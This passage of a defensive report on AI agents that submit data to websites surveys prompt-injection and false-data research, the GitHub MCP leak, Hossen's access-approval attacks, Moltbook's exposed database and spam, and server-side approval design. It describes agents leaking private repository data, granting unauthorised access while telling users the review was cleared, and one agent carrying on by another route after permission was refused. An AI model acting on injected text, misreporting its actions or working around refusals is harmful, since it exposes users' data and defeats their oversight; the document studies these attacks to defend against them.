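| Instructions in content from a trustworthy site | The supplier is honest, but a customer's comment on its page contains the instruction | Anyone who can post on the site |
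| False data that the agent takes as fact | A contractor's email appears to include the director's confirmation that the guard is repaired | Anyone whose text the agent reads |

The model reads a tool's description before it calls anything, so instructions hidden there can work even if the agent never uses the tool. According to Google, they can also be hidden in the names of tools and inputs. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides for the W3C group, points out that a dishonest site can do harm without hidden instructions. A clothes shop's search tool might have inputs for the shopper's age, location and whether they are pregnant, and an agent that knows the answers might supply them. Even on an honest site, an agent may not know whether a tool called "finalizeCart" displays the cart or completes the purchase.

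Instructions in a comment or review are harder for a user to anticipate, because the site's owner has done nothing wrong. Google calls this "contaminated outputs". WebMCP's `untrustedContentHint` is meant for tools that return such text.

An agent that reads false data keeps working on the task its user set. It still files this year's declaration for the right firm, but bases an answer on the false data.

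### Submissions that carry instructions onward

Submissions can also carry injected text to the website and to agents that later read it. Suppose the registry adds a box for remarks and uses a language model to pick out declarations that need a human check. A firm could write remarks that instruct the model to pass its declaration. An insurer's agent could later read the same text in the public entry. Agents on Moltbook face this risk all the time because they read each other's posts.

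Huang's slides list this as "input injection", in which the input to a site's tool attacks the site. The WebMCP group discussed it on 11 December 2025, after the chair, Anssi Kostiainen, noticed that the group's security document didn't cover it. According to W3C's draft minutes, Huang wasn't sure it was a concern for WebMCP yet, because it depends on the site having a language model on its end. Johann Hofmann wanted to exclude it from the threat model, the list of attacks a design is meant to withstand, but thought a note in the specification could help. Jeff Whelpley agreed. The group passed no resolution on it.

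Leaving it out is reasonable for a browser standard, since a browser can't know what a server does with the values it receives. But site owners then have to deal with the problem themselves, and an owner who reads only the specification may not learn of it. The registry's current form is fairly safe, but a box for remarks would be much riskier. Two of the form's values are true-or-false answers, one is a year, and the registry can check the registration number and the director's name against its own records.

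Some site owners may hope that agents will filter out harmful submissions. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) tested whether agents do this when a user deliberately asks them to exploit a known flaw in a website, so their results concern malicious requests, not prompt injection. They set up 44 documented flaws in twelve families of web applications and built interfaces for agents from the applications' ordinary tasks, without looking at the flaws. They then tried every attack three ways: on the original site, with a script that called the new interface, and with an agent.

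With Claude Code and an interface that offered one tool per task, 40 of the 44 flaws (91%) remained exploitable. The other four attacks failed because the interface lacked an operation or input they needed. With Codex, 40 flaws were also exploitable, and with Grok Build, 38 were. No attack failed because an agent refused it. In one case, the user asked only for the last step of a fraudulent refund, and the agent took the earlier steps the attack required on its own, looking up the order and starting the return.

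The design of the interface mattered far more:

| Interface | Flaws still exploitable with Claude Code | Ordinary tasks the interface supports |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per server operation | 42 of 44 | 46 of 50 |
| One tool per task, with limited inputs | 40 of 44 | 42 of 50 |
| One tool that takes a question in plain language | 17 of 44 | 23 of 50 |

The plain-language interface looks much safer partly because it supports fewer tasks. On the 21 tasks that all three designs support, it let through 9 of 17 attacks, compared with 16 and 15 for the other two. A server-side planner turned each question into values of a fixed type, which often removed the harmful part.

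Yang and Hu gave the agent five attempts at each request and counted a flaw as exploitable if at least one succeeded. The percentages also depend on interfaces that Yang and Hu built, so they aren't estimates of how many real sites are vulnerable. But they suggest that the registry can't rely on agents to do its server's checking.

### A public post as an outlet for private data

The best-documented case of a write action leaking private data involves both reading and writing on GitHub. GitHub users can keep both private and public repositories (collections of files), and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read issues and propose changes, called pull requests, on its user's behalf.

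In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how a stranger's GitHub issue could turn those abilities against the user. The researchers set up a public repository and several private ones, then posted an issue containing injected instructions on the public one. When the user asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the instructions, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a public pull request. This exposed the names of the user's private projects, their plan to move to South America and their salary.

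The researchers demonstrated this on accounts they had prepared, and Invariant Labs reports no real victim. But every tool worked as designed. The agent had permission to read the private files and to post publicly, and the user had asked for something harmless. By default, the agent's software asked the user to confirm each call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow all calls.

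In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. A public write action provides the third element. The agent doesn't need to send the data directly to the attacker, who can read it on the public page.

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix the problem just by changing its server, and recommends letting an agent work with only one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but the case supports its recommendation, since an agent restricted to the public repository would have had nothing private to post. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a scan for secrets, such as access tokens, in agents' tool calls to public repositories. The scan blocks a common and damaging kind of leak, but because it looks for credentials, it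 would probably miss a salary or a plan to move abroad.

The agent in the example filing has all three parts of the trifecta: it reads the firm's email, some of that email comes from strangers, and it writes to a public register. The form has only a few short fields, which limits how much the agent could leak. A remarks box would let it leak more, which is another reason for the registry to leave one out.

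### Two sentences that made agents approve access

Hossen tested whether text on one site could make an agent grant access to the user's account on another site. The agents ran Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 with browser-use, an open-source framework for controlling a browser. The test sites treated every request from the agent's browser as coming from the signed-in user.

In one task, the user asks for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on that page presents an access review as a required first step. The review is on a different site, and approving it gives an outside application access to the user's account. In the other task, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup steps in a guide, and the note supplies a web address that will receive the account's billing events from then on.

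Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. The action was an approval in 53 runs and the registration of an address in the other 20. When Hossen replaced the attack note with a harmless one, the agents sent no request for either action in 92 runs. The attack note read like an ordinary workplace instruction and didn't tell the agent to disregard its task. In the example Hossen prints, the agent told the user that it had cleared the access review so that the export could proceed.

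Hossen then compared two defences on the approval task with Claude Haiku 4.5. The first was an instruction telling the model not to trust page text and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The second was a check on the site's server. Before the agent opened any page, the server received a list of the approvals that the user's task allowed.

| Defence | Attacks completed, neutral pages | Attacks completed, pages with revealing labels | Legitimate approvals completed |
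|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check on the server | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The labelled pages marked the injected note as untrusted and used standard OAuth terms. The instruction looks like a strong defence on those pages, but real attackers have no reason to label their text. A company that tests its agent only on obvious attacks could easily overestimate how well the agent resists real ones.

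The server's check blocked all 70 attack runs across both tasks and both models. The agents were just as misled as before, and some tried again after a refusal, bringing the total to 103 requests. In 49 of the 53 blocked approval runs, the agent's final report listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would manually give the approval that the server had blocked.

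In another test, the user authorised access to one account, but the page requested access to a different one with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs. GPT-5.5 detected the difference and didn't approve the wrong account in any of its eight runs. A more capable model can therefore detect a mismatch when the user names the account, although GPT-5.5 completed every attack when the user's task named no account.

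The 73 out of 73 result applies to one prominent note per task and isn't a general success rate. On an earlier version of the pages, gpt-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs. When Hossen used a less direct note in small print, gpt-5.4 approved access in no runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 4 of 10. The server's check also had information that few sites have today, namely that an agent was in control and what the user had asked for. The registry could get much the same information from a permission tied to the exact answers the director approved.

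### False data inside a legitimate task

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that corrupt the facts an agent relies on without changing the user's task. An agent receives most of its data in a structured format, where punctuation separates fields such as an email's sender and its contents. The email service fills in the sender, so the agent has reason to trust that field, but the contents can be anything. Unlike ordinary software, which follows the punctuation exactly, a language model interprets it approximately, so it can mistake text inside one email for a second email from someone else.

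The researchers found this weakness in Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and a browser agent called Nanobrowser. The software for a web agent typically gives the model a simplified list of the buttons and text on a page. In the researchers' example, a shopper asks for a summary of product reviews, and one review imitates an entry in that list. The model chooses what looks like a button for reading more, but the software presses "Buy Now". Claude in Chrome asked the user before clicking, but its message didn't identify the button. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random labels that a reviewer can't predict.

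Three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, accepted comments that falsely appeared to come from a project's maintainer. They also approved harmful code after reading a record of a review that never took place. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. A similar attack could target the example filing, in which the firm must state that it has inspected its equipment. A contractor's document could contain text that looks like the result of a check the agent has already made.

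Choi and colleagues compared defences using GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The 935 attacks that used injected instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of cases, even without an added defence, while the 108 attacks that used false data succeeded in 49.1%.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
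| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random characters in the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting what each tool may do (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Tracking where every value came from (CaMeL, strict version) | 0% | 36.5% |

Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but with it the agent finished fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. This version records which values came from untrusted text and restricts their use. Random characters take few resources and reduce usefulness only slightly, and they work best when the agent has to read one particular field. They did less to stop an attacker from adding a fake item to a list, such as an extra payment that the agent included in a total.

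These tests used models from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The gap between the two kinds of attack is still informative because it occurred within the same model. Training against injected instructions worked well on this benchmark but did little against false data.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Google's guidance for agent developers recommends several layers of protection. One, called spotlighting, is to mark text from outside and tell the model to treat it as data. The software can wrap the text in special tags, which adds little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can make the rest of the text appear trusted. Alternatively, the software can convert the text into Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. An attacker can't fake a tag inside the encoded text, but it takes up about a third more tokens.

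Google also suggests classifiers, which scan text for injected instructions before the model sees it, and critics, which are separate models that compare a planned action with the user's request. The agent's software can also reject very long tool outputs and restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task. Google presents these as layers of defense because it doesn't think the model alone can guarantee safety.

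Classifiers have done poorly in recent tests. In the AgentDojo tests, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected 326 of the 935 attacks with injected instructions and none of the 108 with false data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested the same classifier and its predecessor on 8,400 emails in matched pairs. In each pair, one email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the classifiers scored 0.59 and 0.43. The test is demanding because the classifiers receive only the email and no information about what the user allowed, but any filter that works this way has the same limitation.

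A critic receives the user's request, but false data doesn't change that request. The critic that Choi and colleagues tested let 94 of the 108 attacks through. It flagged the other 14 for human review but gave the right reason for only one, so someone reviewing the other 13 would have looked for the wrong problem.

Training a model to resist injection can have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injected instructions. They gave both models an email tool and asked only for a summary. When an email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, Llama sent a reply 54% of the time and SecAlign 88%. On a separate set of injected emails, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about only 55% of them, while Llama warned about 90%. The comparison covers one training method on one model, so it doesn't show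 that resistance training generally has these effects.

Telling the agent its limits seems more useful when nobody is attacking it. In another of their tests, a colleague's email contained one request the agent was allowed to carry out and another that involved writing to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The director could tell the agent not to treat any fault as closed without asking, but Hossen's results show that such an instruction gives much weaker protection against deliberate manipulation.

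None of these methods reveals whether a statement is true. If the contractor reports that the guard has been replaced, the agent's software can wrap the report in tags, encode it and scan it for instructions, but the model will still read that the guard has been replaced.

### Injected text on the open web

Three studies from 2026 looked for injected text on public websites. They found plenty of it, most of it crude.

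In April, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google's researchers looked for typical phrases, had the Gemini model sort the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found many pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and text meant to keep agents away. Attempts to steal data were few and simple. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of pages, so it's hard to say how much that increase matters.

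In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive and confirmed injected text on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Including two further sources, they found 15,387 instances. More than half were meant to disrupt any AI system that read the page, for example by making it produce random output, and only 13 were meant to extract data.

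Many instances were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Some of those meant to expose visitors were instructions in sign-up and submission forms telling any AI to include a particular word in its answer. An agent that obeys reveals itself and may put a meaningless word into its user's application. A site owner who uses this trick should therefore expect it to spoil some submissions from honest users.

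Unit 42's March report, based on the company's own monitoring data, describes more attempts to trigger write actions. Some pages were written to make an agent buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation or send $5,000 to someone's PayPal account. Attempts to trigger these unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of those it classified. Another page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. This text reaches the reviewer the same way a firm's remarks reach the registry's model. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in actual use, and its examples don't show that any agent paid.

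Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey injected text from the web. In 5,200 trials, 13 models complied in at most 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, and in about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. The task was to summarise a page, so the trials didn't measure how often injected text would make an agent buy or file something.

A more serious limit of these figures is that both searches of Common Crawl began with known phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instances they found tried to replace the model's task outright, which is partly a result of searching for text that does so. Hossen's note contained no such phrase, so neither search would have been likely to find it. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, and nobody can search the emails and shared documents that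 an agent reads for a firm. The studies are good evidence that crude attacks are common and mostly fail, but not of how common subtler ones are.

### Are models becoming resistant?

The evidence of improvement is strongest for plain injected instructions. In an older benchmark described in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, they worked on a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. In the AgentDojo tests, the rate for GPT-5.2 was 0.2%. The two benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a drop this large probably reflects real progress.

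Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similarly low rate until the attacker could adapt. They targeted an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for a summary. Fixed attack emails made it send a reply in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had another model rewrite the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, in three separate series of up to 15 attempts each. The success rate rose to 96.7%, and the rewriting model's first email worked 61.4% of the time. Most of the successful emails included a made-up earlier message from the user granting permission. The best of them also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

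The attacking model had access to the assistant's standing instructions, which gave it an advantage. But someone attacking a widely sold agent could buy the same product and practise on it, so fixed tests probably understate the risk from a determined attacker.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that better training can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a contractor's email says that the guard was replaced this morning and that the director has agreed to declare no open faults. The agent should file if this is true, but not if the contractor made it up. If the agent can't check, it has the same information either way, so it must file with the same probability, *p*. It then files a false declaration with probability *p* when the email is a lie and wrongly holds back with probability 1 − *p* when the email is true, so the two error rates add up to 1. For example, an agent that resists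 95% of such lies also refuses 95% of the honest emails that look the same.

The proof is simple and correct as far as it goes. Its weak point is the assumption that the agent can't check which case it is in. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish that such indistinguishable cases will always exist. Here, the agent could tell the two cases apart if the director signed the message or if the agent asked the director. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent endless situations, while each method of checking covers only some of them. That is why they say in their title that agents "may" always fall for prompt injection.

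The theorem doesn't rule out further progress against injected instructions. A better model can recognise, without checking any facts, that an agent shouldn't take instructions for filling in a safety declaration from a comment on a supplier's page. But Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, expects attacks to keep changing and says the problem can't be solved once and for all. The NCSC also has doubts about a complete fix.

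When a lie is plausible, whether the agent can check it matters more than how well its model resists manipulation. The example filing is a favourable case because only two of its answers depend on the state of the equipment, and the director can confirm both in a minute. An agent that handles a firm's correspondence all day will read many claims that nobody has arranged to check.

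## How do false and mass-produced submissions get in?

Someone who wants a false statement on a website can use prompt injection to mislead an honest user's agent, post the statement under another agent's name, or create thousands of agents to repeat it. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, allowed the last two methods when it launched on 28 January 2026.

Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that AI had written all of the site's code. Three days after the launch, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's whole database.

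### The open database

The code of a web page often includes a key that identifies the site's database project. Any visitor can find this key, which is harmless if the database has rules about which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so its public key gave access to everything. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the exposed data included:

- API keys for 1.5 million agents
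- records of about 17,000 human owners
- 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for other companies' services

Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent. The researchers could also change records without any agent's key, which they proved by editing an existing post.

Moltbook closed the database in stages, with help from Wiz:

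| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the exposed database |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the records of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more exposed records, including about 29,000 email addresses |
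| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining records |

Three hours is quick for a small site, but outsiders could still change posts for 75 minutes after the first fix. Wiz considers write access a far greater risk than a data leak. That seems right for Moltbook, because many of the agents reading the posts had access to their users' files, passwords and online services (Roytburg, 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*), so an altered post could carry injected text to all of them under a trusted agent's name.

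The same mistake at the registry would let an outsider change a firm's answer about open faults without filing anything. Signed requests and narrow permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the change would bypass the code that checks them.

Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, so others may have too. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people exploited the site's flaws to stage some of its most famous posts, including one in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a language that humans couldn't read. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traced several viral themes to accounts that people were probably directing, but found mixed evidence about the secret language.

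### Three separate failures

Moltbook's open database exposed keys that let outsiders act as existing agents. The site also didn't limit registration, so one person could create any number of agents, all with valid keys. And it had no way to check whether a post came from an AI agent, a simple script or a person.

Securing the database and replacing the keys fixed the problem of stolen credentials, but people could still flood the site through their own accounts. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes two spam campaigns on 31 January, hours before Wiz reported the flaw. Two accounts, probably run by one person, produced 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in one minute. Some of the posts imitated system instructions to make other agents upvote and follow.

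Another flood of comments came on 5 February, after Moltbook had replaced every key. Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, nearly a third of the total in the data, and had posted almost all of them that day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes all four accounts to a single operator, but acknowledges that the unusually varied comments could point to several.

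Limiting registration would not have stopped either flood, because the first needed only two accounts and the second only four. Limiting how often each account could post would have made both much smaller. A site therefore needs both limits.

### What a count of agents shows

A pledge signed by 880 agents could have anywhere from one to 880 people behind it. The 1.5 million agents belong to 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 each, and at that ratio ten people would be behind the pledge. But the agents may be unevenly distributed. If 16,999 owners had one agent each, the last owner would have nearly 1.5 million.

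Some agents on Moltbook may not have had an owner. Each agent's record included a token for claiming it, which suggests that an agent could exist before anyone claimed it. In June 2026, Moltbook counted about 207,000 of its 2.9 million registered agents as human-verified.

Many registered agents are also inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that about 185,000 active agents wrote more than 4 million posts, while Moltbook was already reporting over 2.8 million registrations by mid-February.

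Even agents with different owners may not be independent. Many of Moltbook's agents ran on the same software, OpenClaw, and read the same instruction file from the site. That file suggested sharing something the agent had "helped your human with". Before the site's shutdown, references to "my human" appeared in 17.2% of the content Li studied. The site had suggested the wording, but a reader might have thought that thousands of agents were independently describing a bond with their owners.

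A list of agent signatures has the same weaknesses. The Pledge Wall asks signers for no credential, so it can't show that two entries came from different senders. A site could make its count more informative by publishing the number of verified owners next to the number of agents and stating which models the agents run on. Readers could then see whether a thousand signatures reflect separate decisions or came from one person's script.

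### What Moltbook changed

Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and replaced every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. It later removed a large amount of spam. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) found that 57,093 posts disappeared between its collections of 9 and 16 February. About 87% of them matched spam keywords, and most of those promoted cryptocurrency tokens.

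In early February, Moltbook also introduced a test meant to keep people from posting. It gives the agent an arithmetic problem in garbled text and five minutes to answer. The site suspends the account after ten failures, according to instructions for agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026).

Meta bought Moltbook in March and hired its founders, Fortune (2026) reported. Moltbook then reportedly cancelled all the keys again and required a person to verify each agent before it could get a new one. DigitalToday reports that new terms make users fully responsible for their agents' actions, whereas the old terms held the AI responsible for posts. Owners still need an X account to sign up.

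New keys shut out anyone who had copied the old ones, and verification makes it harder to create agents in bulk. Neither stops a verified owner from writing a post and sending it with the agent's key, which the test was supposed to prevent.

### Can a test show that a poster is an AI?

The original CAPTCHA was a puzzle that was easy for people and hard for computers. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes how AI models learned to solve first the distorted text and then the pictures, so sites had to look for unusual behaviour instead. A puzzle therefore won't reliably keep agents from signing an open letter meant for humans.

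*aCAPTCHA* proposes reversing the test by setting a task with a time limit that an agent can meet but a person can't. Moltbook's test is similar, but its five-minute limit gives a patient person enough time to solve the puzzle by hand. A shorter limit would prevent that, but a person could still give the puzzle to a language model and then post their own text. 10a Labs notes that people can get past Moltbook's test in both ways.

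*Proof-of-Agentness* describes a more varied test, in which the site makes up a small situation, describes it in ordinary language and asks a question about it. The site can calculate the answer from its own record of the situation, but the visitor has to understand the description. The site then combines the result with passive signals and any verified statement the agent makes about itself, and uses the overall score to decide which protected actions to allow.

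Varied questions are harder to pass with a simple script, so they could help against crude bots. But a correct answer is only evidence that an agent took part, not that the agent chose to post or wrote the text.

These tests can also shut out honest agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account called eudaemon_0 that made 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them within five seconds of the previous one. A person could hardly have typed that fast, yet Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing its test. Ignoring instructions in posts is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but an agent that does this may also fail a test that arrives through the same channel.

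A site can use the timing of posts, instead of questions, to estimate whether an agent is acting on its own. OpenClaw agents typically check Moltbook every few hours, so Li expected autonomous agents to post at regular intervals and human prompting to disturb the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their average, then classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

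I would not read those percentages as a census of humans and machines, and the method explains why.

A script on a timer would look autonomous even if it only repeated one sentence. An agent that woke every four hours but posted only half the time, at random, would score about 0.7 and count as unclear. Li uses the shutdown to validate the method, but writes in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents did.

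The distinction is also blurry. 10a Labs points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so a real agent may be delivering its owner's message. Researchers studying the site must allow for this uncertainty. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for example, limits its findings to text that looks agent-like because it didn't check that the accounts were non-human.

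The registry needs to know who is behind a filing more than whether an AI sent it. A declaration typed by the director is as acceptable as one from the firm's agent. *aCAPTCHA* observes that a person, a script and an agent enrolled by the same operator can all receive identical OAuth tokens. That would be a serious problem for a forum that promises only AI posts, but the registry can accept it if the token reliably identifies the firm.

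### Limits on registration

Other sites try to limit new accounts. AgentsAccess' *Register an agent* describes a marketplace where only a signed-in person can register an agent, and each person can own up to ten. Under that limit, Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would have required at least 150,000 human accounts, but it had only 17,000 owners. Someone who can open a hundred accounts can still register a thousand agents, so the limit depends on how well the site checks those accounts.

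agenttool's *AGENTS-ONLY.md* takes a more open approach. Registration is free and anonymous, but the agent has to supply its own cryptographic keys and complete an 18-bit proof of work, a small computing task. Such a task normally requires guessing until a value with a rare property turns up. At 18 bits, this takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, guesses on average. A computer that makes a million guesses per second would need about a quarter of a second for one registration and four and a half days for 1.5 million.

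The site could make the task harder, but registration would then take longer for honest users too. At 28 bits, the same computer would need about four and a half minutes per registration, and a person with an old laptop might give up before finishing one. Completing 1.5 million registrations would take that computer nearly 13 years, but someone with a thousand such computers could still finish in under five days.

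Two of the routes in auth.md offer further ways to limit registration. In one, the user confirms an email address, and in the other, a trusted agent provider vouches for the user.

| Limit | Cost to honest users | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents per verified person | A person has to sign up first, and some users need more than ten agents | One person with several accounts |
| Small computing task | A short wait, longer on slow machines | Anyone who can afford enough computing |
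| Confirmed email address | The user has to respond and reveal an address | One person with many addresses |
| Trusted agent provider | Users of small or self-run agents may have no way in | Several accounts with one provider, or a provider that checks users poorly |

The computing task protects privacy best, but it doesn't show a site how many people are registering. With a provider's statement, the site can at least recognize a returning user. An email address is a reasonable compromise for many sites, though anyone who owns a domain can create thousands of addresses on it.

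None of these limits controls what an agent does after it registers, so a site also has to limit posts per account. It has to limit posts per owner too, because someone with ten agents could otherwise post ten times as much.

### When open registration is good enough

agenttool defends open registration on principle. Its document welcomes any form of intelligence, including people, who register "as agents" and use the same process as software. It therefore has no need to tell the two apart. There is also a practical case for openness. On a discussion forum, readers can judge a post by its contents, and a strict identity check may do more harm to hobbyists and people who need anonymity than a few fake accounts would. Wiz is fairly forgiving as well, and attributes Moltbook's missing limits to how new such sites are.

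This defence is convincing for a forum where people read the posts and nothing depends on how many accounts agree. It is less convincing when the site counts accounts, for example to rank posts by votes or to report support for a pledge. One person with a thousand agents can then outvote several hundred people with one agent each.

It also weakens when the readers are agents that can act on what they read. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 Moltbook posts, or about 1.5%, as malicious, including scams and attempts to steal credentials. SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports that Permiso, an identity security company, found agents claiming false authority and telling other agents to delete their accounts. Although most Moltbook posts were chatter, the harm a malicious post could do depended on what the agents reading it had access to.

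Anonymous registration is unsuitable for submissions that bind someone or that others rely on as a record. If the registry accepts filings only from accounts linked to a firm, and allows only one current declaration for each firm and year, someone with a million agents can't add a million valid declarations. They could still overload the server, so the registry would also need to limit requests.

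But an impostor needs only one account if the registry links it to the wrong firm. So the registry should put more effort into checking which firm each account belongs to than into proving that each agent is an AI or counting how many agents a person owns.

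## What can stop a wrong submission before it takes effect?

The registry can check which account sent a declaration, what the agent's permission covers and whether the year is right, but it needs the director to check whether the worn guard still needs a part. It should therefore show the director the answers before publishing them. This review is only useful if the agent can't skip it and the director sees exactly what the agent will file.

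### Who can enforce a pause?

The page, the agent's software or the server can ask for confirmation.

| Who asks | How | How a wrong filing could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The page | A confirmation box, or a WebMCP tool that asks for input | The agent sends its request straight to the server, or clicks "OK" itself |
| The agent's software | A prompt before the tool runs, perhaps because of `consequentialHint` | The software doesn't ask, or the user has turned prompts off |
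| The server | It holds the declaration until a separate approval arrives | The director approves without reading, or the agent manages to approve |

According to Chrome for Developers, WebMCP's draft includes a function, `requestUserInteraction()`, that lets a tool ask for the user's input while it runs. The registry could use it to ask the director the question about open faults. But the question exists only in the page, so an agent that builds its own request won't trigger it.

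A prompt from the agent's software covers more routes, but the registry can't tell whether the software showed one. And refusing a prompt may not stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

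The server is the only one of the three that can enforce a pause, because every route to the public register goes through it. It can accept the agent's request, store the values and leave the register unchanged until someone approves them. Base and OpenTrain already hold some agents' actions this way.

### A filing in two steps

With a pause on the server, the example filing could go like this:

1. The agent sends the five values with a token that allows drafting but not filing. The server checks the format, saves the values as draft 4417 and replies that the draft is awaiting approval.
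2. The server calculates a digest of the saved values and notifies the director through the registry's phone app, which the director set up earlier.
3. The app shows a summary that the server has written from the saved values.
4. The director approves with a fingerprint. The app signs the draft number and the digest, and sends both to the server.
5. The server checks the signature, confirms that the director may file for the firm and compares the approved digest with the saved draft. If they match, it writes the public entry and issues a receipt number.

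The phone matters because the agent doesn't control it. If the director approved in the agent's browser, the agent could press the approve button itself. An emailed link would be little better, since this agent reads the firm's email. A firm that doesn't want the app could use a security key that the director has to touch.

The server itself has to write the summary of the filing, because an agent that had followed injected text could describe a false declaration as routine. The agent's own explanation should appear separately, as in AAuth.

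The digest ties the approval to the exact answers. If the agent changes an answer after the director opens the draft, the digests no longer match, and the server has to ask for approval again.

The wording of the summary matters too, because a director in a hurry could easily approve a line that reads "No open faults: yes". The registry could instead write "Every repair is finished, including any that is waiting for parts." It could also leave that answer blank, have the director fill it in and compare it with the agent's draft. In the example, the director would presumably answer that a repair is unfinished, the two answers would differ, and the server would hold the filing. I know of no test of this with real filers. The comparison also fails if a contractor's false email has convinced both the agent and the director that the guard is fixed.

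If the director rejects the draft, the server should close it and accept no new draft from that agent until the director allows one. Otherwise, the agent could keep sending drafts until the director gave in.

### If the reply gets lost

Suppose the server saves the draft, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the agent, and the agent tries again.

To make retries safe, the agent can choose a random identifier for the draft and send it with every attempt. If the server has already saved the same values under that identifier, it returns the existing draft number instead of creating another draft. If the values differ, it should return an error, because either version could be the one the agent meant. The director's app needs the same protection in the fourth step. A second approval of draft 4417 should return the receipt number from the first, without adding another entry.

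The server should also let the agent look up a draft's status. An agent that can read "filed, receipt 90215" has no reason to submit it again.

### Time to withdraw

The director may notice the mistake an hour after approving. The registry could wait a day before publishing an approved declaration, and count the moment of approval as the filing date so that the delay doesn't make any firm miss its deadline. During that day, insurers can't see the entry, so the firm can withdraw it before anyone has relied on it. After publication, the registry can only add a correction.

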